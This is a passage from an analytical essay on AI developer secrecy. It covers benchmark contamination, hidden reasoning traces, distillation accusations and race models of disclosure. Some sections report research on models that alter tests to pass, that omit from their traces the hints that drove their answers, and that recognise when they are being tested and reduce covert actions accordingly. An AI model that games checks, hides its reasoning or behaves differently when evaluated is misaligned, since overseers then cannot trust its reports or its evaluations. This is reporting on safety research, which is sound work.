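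They could still make partial checks, the best of which is a larger version of the comparison by date. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They counted how often each problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a rough measure of how often it might have appeared in the training data. Among older problems, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, with the odds of passing a test case rising by 4.5% for each unit of the logarithm of the count. They found no such relationship among newer problems.

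If popular problems were easier, popularity should have correlated with success both before and after the cutoff, so memorisation is the better explanation, though Roberts and colleagues could not rule out a hidden factor that changed over time. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, GPT-4 solved none of the 73 problems from after the cutoff.

This check was possible because OpenAI had disclosed the cutoff date, which can hardly have helped competitors much. The check works only for tests that add questions steadily over the years. Most exams and benchmarks come out all at once, so every question falls on the same side of the cutoff.

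Another check hides part of a test question and asks the model to supply it. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), GPT-4 could fill in hidden answers from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, in 57% of cases. OpenAI's own search had put contamination of MMLU at about 0.6%. The two figures measure different things, and a capable model could sometimes guess a missing answer without having seen it. Still, the gap is big enough to warrant an independent look at the training data.

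Researchers can also write new questions or keep them secret. According to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*, the later programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro collects problems as contests open, before anyone has posted solutions. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes hiding a test from the model and revealing only the results, but then readers have to trust the test's owner instead of the developer.

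Even honest outside testing can make a benchmark less reliable. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) examines how researchers who tested OpenAI's models through its services sent the company benchmark questions that it could then use for training. *TRUCE* cites an estimate that researchers leaked more than 4 million pieces of test data to closed models in this way.

### What became of the promised advisers

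There is no readily available public record of who the promised advisers were, which details they received or what they advised. OpenAI may have consulted people privately, so the missing record does not prove that it broke the promise.

OpenAI asked the experts in the system card to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4, not to advise on whether to publish the model's size. It began recruiting them in August 2022, seven months before it promised to seek outside advice. The Financial Times (2023) reported that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

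OpenAI's later *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* is also about testing. It describes outside partners who have assessed OpenAI's models since the launch of GPT-4, to confirm claims about abilities and safeguards or to add evidence. This testing is useful, and arguably more urgent than advice on disclosure, but it doesn't answer the question OpenAI said it would put to advisers.

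OpenAI did not become more open about GPT-4's construction. In May 2024 Stanford CRFM still found no disclosure of the model's size, computing power, hardware or data sources, and for each of these it cited the sentence from March 2023. If there were advisers, outsiders can't tell whether they recommended continued secrecy or OpenAI overruled them.

OpenAI could have made the promise checkable without revealing anything technical about GPT-4. It could have named the advisers, set a deadline and published a summary of their recommendation, including any disagreement.

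### Did secrecy protect OpenAI's lead?

Rivals caught up with GPT-4 within about a year. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and both companies reported scores that matched or beat GPT-4's on most of the common benchmarks. Secrecy didn't hold competitors back for long, but it may still have helped OpenAI. Google and Anthropic might have caught up months earlier if they had known the details it withheld, and a few months were worth a lot of money in 2023.

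It is also unclear how much published research helped OpenAI's competitors, because no public evidence separates the contributions of papers, former OpenAI staff and independent work. Published research certainly helped OpenAI. Researchers at Google published the Transformer design in 2017, and a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the work on human feedback that the GPT-4 report cites. Every competitor could read the same papers. Some also had people who knew OpenAI's methods from working there, since former OpenAI employees had co-founded Anthropic (Silicon Republic, 2023).

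The competitive reason for secrecy was plausible in March 2023, though nobody outside the companies can say how much the secrecy helped them. It was much weaker by the spring of 2024, when other companies had models as good as GPT-4. Sutskever had also said that safety was not the main reason for withholding GPT-4's details. The remaining argument is that OpenAI may have reused GPT-4's methods in later models, so disclosing them would still have revealed something about those models. That might justify withholding the training method, but it is harder to see how it justifies withholding a list of data sources that would have let researchers recheck the exam scores.

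### Limits on publication at Google DeepMind

The Transformer is probably the best example of what a company can lose by publishing, since Google published the design and its strongest competitor used it. By 2025 Google DeepMind had apparently learned from this. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

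The remark comes from a Financial Times report of April 2025. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its edge in AI. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely.

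A six-month delay fits the commercial reason for secrecy quite well. It is also better than the open-ended silence about GPT-4 in one respect, since the public eventually gets the paper.

More worryingly, Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Publishing an unflattering comparison wouldn't show competitors how to copy Google's models. Withholding it protects Google's reputation but leaves users with too favourable a picture of the product. A weakness in a rival's model might justify a delay while the rival fixes it, but after that, withholding the work mostly harms the model's users.

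These accounts come from unnamed scientists, some of whom had left DeepMind, and people whose papers the company blocked have reason to be annoyed. According to *Shifting Tides*, a post on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that the changes tell researchers early what they will be able to publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Citing that number doesn't really address the complaint, which was about the papers that were not published.

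### System cards after GPT-4

Google also faced criticism that spring over a safety disclosure. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" and published a six-page model card, its equivalent of a system card, three weeks later. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes a letter's complaint that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations". Google had also refused to confirm whether government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. The case for keeping testers' identities secret is weak, because naming them would reveal nothing about how Google built the model.

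OpenAI's later system cards, like the 2023 GPT-4 report, describe training data only in broad categories. The 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, describes "diverse datasets" that include public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores this passage zero on how the company acquired its data. The card lists slightly more categories than the GPT-4 report did, but readers still couldn't use it, or the summary OpenAI later posted under California's AB 2013, to check whether a test question was in the training set. The card also omits the models' size and the computing power used to train them.

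## Hidden reasoning traces and the copying of models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning trace can run to thousands of words of attempts, checks and corrections, but OpenAI chose to show users only a model-written summary. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 had concerned how it built the model, whereas a trace is text that customers pay for and that the model generates in response to their questions. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that OpenAI billed developers for text they could not read.

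OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning trace among the reasons for hiding it from users. For monitoring, a trace is good evidence of how a model reached its answer only if the developer has not trained the model to write acceptable things there. Without that training, the trace may contain things that OpenAI would not want a customer to read, so OpenAI kept it private.

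That is a decent reason not to show raw traces to every ChatGPT user. It doesn't explain why OpenAI would refuse a researcher who asks for them and knows what they are, but competitive advantage does. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. It also published several full traces from an early version of o1, but it chose the examples itself.

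### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. The dispute is over competitors who distill a developer's models without permission.

The student's developer first collects questions, ideally ones whose answers a program can check. It sends them to the teacher, saves the responses, and throws out any that are wrong or garbled. It then trains the student to predict the saved text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a question $x$ and a saved text of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

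$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This sum is small when the student gives a high probability to each token that the teacher actually wrote.

Suppose the question is 47 × 36. If the saved text is just "1692", the sum in the training objective has very few terms, and the student must learn to go straight from question to answer. If the text is "47 × 30 = 1410, 47 × 6 = 282, 1410 + 282 = 1692", the sum has many more terms, each belonging to a step that a small model can manage and reuse elsewhere. On a hard problem, the trace also records dead ends and how the teacher got out of them. A summary such as "split the multiplication into tens and units" describes the method but gives the student no practice in carrying it out.

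### How much the traces teach

The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration of copying a model through its reasoning traces in January 2025. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) describes how DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to generate about 800,000 examples, with false starts and self-corrections left in. DeepSeek filtered the examples and fine-tuned six existing open models on them, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It did not give these models reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that had produced R1's own reasoning.

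DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports that the student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The same starting model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Copying a strong teacher therefore worked much better than reinforcement learning alone, and it needed far less computing power.

A student model may not need many traces. Soon after R1's release, a team led from Stanford University published s1, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen questions with traces from Google's Gemini. Fine-tuning raised the model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The starting model was already quite capable, so the traces may have drawn out existing skills rather than taught new ones, but either effect would be useful to a rival.

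Anthropic and OpenAI have since compared full traces with summaries. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 许 reported that a student model Anthropic trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. A student trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, so it failed 44% more tasks. How much protection the summaries provide depends on the student's starting score. If it could already solve 70% of the tasks, training on the summaries added almost nothing. If it began at 50%, the summaries gave it about 70% of the benefit of the full traces.

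*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found exact traces worked better than summaries for training student models on coding and defensive security work. Both companies had an interest in this result, though the work on R1 would lead us to expect it.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling American models to "free-ride" on them, in a memo to a US House committee (Taipei Times, 2026). The same month, Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests aimed at cloning Gemini (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*). Anthropic then accused three Chinese developers of the same practice in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and OpenAI made a further accusation in September.

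| Accuser | Accused | Scale, by the accuser's count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| OpenAI, September | People working for Moonshot AI, behind a "core cluster" of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users around 24 and 25 July; 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July |

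Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three campaigns. Reasoning was only part of what the companies sought. DeepSeek had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, but also used it to grade other answers. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces in a later phase, while MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the examples it had used to train its small models on R1's output. That many exchanges could have helped with particular skills, but could hardly account for a whole frontier model.

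In a June letter, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it knew of. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Сизов (2026) reported in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*, on a Ukrainian technology site, that the accused companies had still not responded a month later.

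Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the American claims about distillation groundless in September. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American companies, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard. Beijing had already made a counter-accusation in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

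The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic itself calls it "widely used and legitimate" in its post. But this doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

Outsiders can't check most of the accusers' evidence. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but its post only names types of evidence, such as internet addresses and account metadata, without reproducing the records. OpenAI gave no technical evidence linking the July campaign to Moonshot. When Johnson (2026) asked for more for *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the company declined "for security reasons". Publishing detection methods might well help the next distiller, but OpenAI could have shown the records to an outside investigator.

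Even complete records would prove only that somebody collected a model's outputs, not how much those outputs contributed to a finished model. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* explains that modern training can use a teacher's outputs at many stages, sometimes only to build a small model that prepares data for another one, which makes the teacher's exact contribution hard to determine. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property for the model, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations. It is quite possible that Moonshot copied Claude's outputs on a large scale and that Kimi K3 is still mostly its own work.

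### Copying without the safeguards

Developers also give a safety reason for hiding traces. A student model can pick up its teacher's abilities without its teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of Zhipu, a Chinese developer that Anthropic accuses of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, makes the same argument about the misuse of copied models.

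As with redactions, outsiders can't easily tell this motive from a commercial one. Anthropic gave up sales by refusing distillers' traffic, which 许 puts at trillions of tokens, but a company might do that either to protect the public or to hold back a competitor.

Hiding the trace also strengthens a developer's legal position. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks it is hard to argue that copying a model's ordinary answers takes a trade secret, because anyone with an account can read them. It thinks the case would be different for full reasoning chains that the developer keeps private. On that view, a company that showed its traces to every customer would lose its best claim against a rival that trained on them.

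### What users can see in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now generally show customers a summary of the reasoning trace. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw traces in February 2025, but began summarising long ones when it released Claude 4 in May. Google replaced Gemini's raw traces with summaries the same month.

The restrictions became tighter in autumn 2026. Anthropic reported that its new defences had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic's figure would not include distillers it failed to detect.

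These measures also burden honest customers. Some developers have to rewrite software that used Claude, and Anthropic's filter blocks some legitimate requests, fewer than one in a thousand by Anthropic's count. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need the trace because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that with only a summary they may let a bad process run longer.

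Developers that release their weights can't hide the trace in this way. Anyone who runs DeepSeek's R1 on their own computers can read its full trace, because the model outputs it before the answer.

### What a summary leaves out

OpenAI's argument for monitoring began by assuming that the trace is "faithful and legible". A trace is faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

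Researchers can't use summaries to measure properly how often a model's reasoning traces mention a hint that changed its answer. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers from each of two models. The first model's traces mention the hint in 40 cases, but the summariser drops half of those mentions. The second model's traces mention it in 20 cases, and the summariser keeps them all. A researcher with only the summaries would count 20 mentions for each model and conclude that their traces mention the hint equally often, when the first model's traces mention it twice as often.

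The same problem affects research on cheating. A model that is supposed to repair a program may instead alter the test that checks the repair. Outsiders can sometimes spot this in the finished code, but they need the trace to learn whether the model wrote down its plan and how often it considered cheating but decided against it. OpenAI mentioned "interesting instances" of such behaviour when it announced o1. Readers could study OpenAI's account of these instances but could not count them themselves.

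Research on open models provides some of the missing evidence. But the difference between Claude's 25% and R1's 39% suggests that a result for one model may not hold for another, and the most capable models have hidden traces.

### Raw traces for outside evaluators

OpenAI has let some outside evaluators read the raw reasoning traces it hides from customers. In 2025 it worked with Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, on training o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. To someone who saw only the model's actions, the training would have looked almost completely successful. But in the raw traces, the trained model remarked more often that it was probably being tested. Further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert actions,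 so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

METR also had access to reasoning traces when it evaluated GPT-5 that year. It found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and occasionally identified METR as the tester. Some passages in the traces were hard to understand. METR could not have learned any of this from GPT-5's scores, and a summary of the traces could easily have hidden those passages.

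This sort of access does the developer little competitive harm, because a scientist needs far fewer traces than most distillers do. A researcher needs about 385 randomly chosen traces to estimate how often a model mentions a hint to within five percentage points. DeepSeek used roughly 2,000 times as many examples to train its small models. The s1 result calls for some caution, since 1,000 traces were enough to improve that model a great deal. However, its developers had selected difficult problems for the purpose, and traces from simple quiz questions with hints would be much less useful to a rival.

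Selective access largely answers the commercial objection and helps with the safety objection. It does less to establish trust, because readers must rely on the evaluator's account of the traces instead of the developer's. The developer usually chooses the evaluator and supplies the traces, and the evaluator can't easily tell whether they are complete. Selective access also doesn't help O'Shei's customers, who want to monitor their own agents.

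Developers could reduce how much outsiders must take on trust without giving distillers much to copy. An evaluator could choose and run the questions itself, so the developer could not pick flattering examples. The developer could also publish a hash of every trace from the test, as Anthropic does for software flaws, and a second evaluator could later check a random sample of traces against the hashes. This would reveal any changes the developer made to those traces after hashing them, but not earlier edits.

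## Race models: whether shared information raises or lowers the danger

Researchers have used mathematical models of races to test the acceleration argument (that secrecy protects everyone by slowing rivals down). In these models, each developer gains by moving fast, but all of them lose if any developer's system causes a disaster.

Whether shared information raises or lowers the danger depends on what a developer shares. It might reveal its standing (how far ahead it is) by publishing an internal model's test scores. It might also publish capability methods, such as a training recipe, or safety methods, such as a way to detect deception. One document can contain all three, but they affect a race differently, and most race models deal only with standing.

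### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that much of the later work builds on. Each team has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, where $s$ is the winner's safety level.

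A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Enmity, $e$, is how much a team minds losing to another. At $e = 0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $d$. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses $s$, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - d$, and its AI would then work with a probability of about $s - d$. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability $s$, which is worth $(1 - e)s$ to the follower. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

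$$(1 - e)s \ge s - d, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{d}{e}.$$

The leader goes up to that limit and chooses $s = d/e$, or complete safety if $d/e$ is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of $s = 0.4$, and the probability of disaster is 60%. With enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses $s = 0.8$, and the probability falls to 20%. To overtake, the follower would then have to cut its safety to 0.4, giving it a 40% chance of a payoff of 1. If it stays behind, it has an 80% chance of a payoff of 0.5. Both options have an expected payoff of 0.4, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

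Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, though they don't spell out the follower's comparison. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive the rule as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

### Why knowing less can be safer

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to $\mu$ equally likely. When $\mu$ is large, differences in capability matter much more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners. To study secrecy, they compare teams that know both capabilities, teams that know only their own, and teams that know neither.

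A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $es$. But the cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at $s = \mu/(2e)$. A team that knows only its own capability $x$ chooses $s = x/(1 + e)$, so stronger teams are more careful. Neither safety level can exceed 1.

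For two teams, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| $\mu$ | Enmity | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. A disclosure policy can't make developers forget their own abilities, but it can affect whether they know each other's. Making capabilities public raises the danger when $\mu$ is 2, lowers it when $\mu$ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, and makes no difference in the first row. The paper's abstract presents information about rivals as a source of danger without this qualification, though the main text says that public information can be safer when $\mu$ and enmity are both low.

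When teams know only their own capability, a team takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes big risks if its rival is close behind. As capability matters more (larger $\mu$), the probability that both teams are weak falls as $1/\mu^2$, while the probability that they are close falls only as $1/\mu$. Keeping capabilities secret is therefore safer when capability matters a great deal.

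That supports the acceleration argument, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to keep their private knowledge secret where capability matters greatly or enmity is high. They also warn in a footnote that such secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to agree on a better arrangement.

### Adding luck

An obvious objection is that the team with the highest score always wins, when research in fact involves a lot of luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write about states racing for a dangerous military technology, replace that assumption with a probability. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability

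$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1) + \exp(mk_2)}.$$

They call $m$ the decisiveness of the race. A state with a score 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time when $m$ is 1, 65% when $m$ is 6, and 99% when $m$ is 50.

When luck matters a lot, cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, and public information becomes safer than private. In an example with $\mu = 1.44$ and enmity of 0.9, the safety ranking of public and private information switches at $m = 6$. Publishing capabilities leads rivals who find out they are far apart to compete less, but it leads rivals who find out they are close to cut safety to win. The second effect is larger only in decisive races.

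Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and early in development, and high in the final stages or when a technology is a further version of an existing one. By that description, frontier AI has probably become more decisive since 2013. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, which suggests that developers know fairly well how much extra computing power will improve a model. Under this race model, secrecy about developers' standing may therefore be safer today, but nobody has measured $m$ well for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to quantify.

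Their historical examples are also mixed. In two of them, secrecy looks like the safer policy. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without provoking its rivals into a race. The Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the United States sped up a satellite programme it had neglected and launched its own satellite four months later.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race for intercontinental missiles, by contrast, was a dangerous one that credible disclosure might have prevented. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases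 to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. Still, the missile race is a useful warning for AI companies. A developer that announces striking internal progress but withholds the evidence is closer to Khrushchev's position than to South Africa's, because its rivals learn that they may be behind but can't tell by how much.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were losing, and they also responded to their opponent's latest move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of a two-company game of this kind. A safe move advances a company by 1, while an unsafe move advances it by 1.5 but adds to its risk of losing everything it has earned. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one.

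In that game, though, the risk falls on the company that takes it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt its rivals too. Players might be more careful if they shared the danger. The experiment still casts some doubt on the hope that a developer who learns it is behind will give up.

### Restraint between rivals

Real developers can slow down, see whether their rivals do the same, and respond, but the teams in Armstrong's 2013 model cannot, because they choose a safety level only once. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this situation and note that questions about what rivals can observe over time do not arise in the 2013 model.

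Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. If either firm's capability exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing no faster than the threshold.

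Each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. A longer delay gives a firm more time to race ahead before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of disaster risk, pacing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by departing from it) only if the delay is short enough. Regardless of the delay, firms race when the risk is lower, and pacing is an equilibrium when it is higher.

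The following example uses the values for growth, discounting and the speed of safety research from one of the paper's illustrations, and assumes a constant risk of disaster for any firm above the threshold. Pacing is then worth 0.40 to each firm. A firm that breaks away gets 0.34 if its rival notices at once and starts racing too, but 0.42 if the rival never notices. In this example, breaking away is worse for a firm than pacing as long as its rival notices within about 0.6 of the model's units of time.

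This result is an argument against developers keeping their position in the race secret. In the 2013 model, a team that learns its rival is close behind can only respond by taking more risk. In this model, it can keep holding back, but only if it can see that the rival is holding back too. A developer that hides its internal progress to avoid speeding up its rivals also makes it harder for them to trust that they can safely slow down.

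More transparency does not always reduce the danger, however. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that cannot restart once they stop, and each learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both firms may race forever. But when each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, shortening the delay somewhat can increase the danger, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when the delay is short enough.

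### When a safety warning reveals progress

A safety disclosure can reveal how a laboratory compares with its rivals even if it doesn't describe the laboratory's methods. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability and decides whether to tell the public. A warning lets defenders prepare, but advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own work.

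In Ding's numerical example, a warning lets defenders cut the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that accelerates adds 4. Warnings therefore reduce the danger if the rival accelerates after fewer than 75% of them. With a moderate reward for reporting, the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings, so warnings make accidents less likely. With a larger reward, the rival always accelerates, and warnings make accidents more likely.

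Laboratories with a valuable lead stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if rivals chase them. With the moderate reward, they report 18% of their dangerous findings, while other laboratories report 28%. Published warnings would therefore include too few from the developers whose models are probably the most dangerous.

Ding also proves that voluntary warnings reduce the danger if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Checking the evidence costs money, and provoking a rival shrinks the laboratory's lead. The laboratory would accept these losses only if the warning prevented more harm to it than the rival's acceleration caused. The proof does not hold if warnings also bring publicity or subsidies, or if the acceleration endangers people whose losses the laboratory doesn't bear. OpenAI's chief executive has raised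 the concern about publicity, calling Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing".

Real developers respond to news about their rivals. Ding cites OpenAI's account of launching an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. News of progress can apparently redirect a competitor's work even when it doesn't include a training recipe. But we can't tell from public records whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

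A confidential channel largely solves the problem in this model. If laboratories can choose to warn defenders privately, the rival accelerates after only 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, and the reduction in accidents is more than six times as large. The private channel in this example reaches fewer defenders but still helps because advanced laboratories that would otherwise stay silent now report.

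### Sharing capability methods

In the models discussed so far, shared information changes what rivals know about each other's progress but leaves their abilities unchanged. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers openness about science, source code, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He weighs the considerations informally, without equations for the race itself, but he covers sharing that can affect rivals' abilities, which the models mostly omit.

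He worries mainly that publishing algorithms and code would make the final stages of a race closer. Suppose a developer needs six more months to build and test controls after the rest of its system is working. If its nearest rival is a year behind, it has time to finish them. If the rival has the same code and is a month behind, the developer may have to choose between the controls and its lead. A close race also makes it harder to use any safety measure that slows a system or reduces its capability.

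In the 2013 formula, sharing also raises the danger if it narrows the leader's advantage. At enmity of 1, cutting the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the probability of disaster from 60% to 90%. Publication can also bring more developers close to the frontier, and Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams always add to the danger when capabilities are public. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

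On the other hand, sharing may reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to do this. Bostrom makes a similar case for commitments to share the benefits of AI, since a developer that would share in a rival's success has less reason to put speed before safety. If the lead shrank to 0.1 but enmity fell to 0.125, the leader would choose $s = 0.8$, and the probability of disaster would be 20%. It is unclear whether a published training recipe would make companies or countries that much friendlier. Any guess would have to rest on politics, which the formula leaves out.

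Sharing could also be part of a bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the competitor that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader gives it other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside authority to enforce it. Unlike with open publication, the leader chooses what to share and can stop if the other side breaks its promise. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology, a moderately hostile competitor that is behind refrains from using the technology unless it catches up. Openly publishing a method could help it catch up and so end its restraint.

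Bostrom notes that if the critical stage is still far off, whatever a developer publishes now would probably have spread by then anyway. The case for withholding capability methods is therefore strongest late in a close race, for recent methods that rivals lack. It is weak for details of how a model was built once competitors have matched that model, as they had matched GPT-4 by 2024.

### Sharing safety methods

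Bostrom is much firmer about safety techniques, writing that openness about them "seems unambiguously good" provided that it does not reveal too much else. One of his reasons for involving outsiders is that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. A hidden flaw may go unnoticed for a long time, whereas an inability to write working code is obvious, so safety work has more to gain than capability work from outsiders who don't share the developer's optimism.

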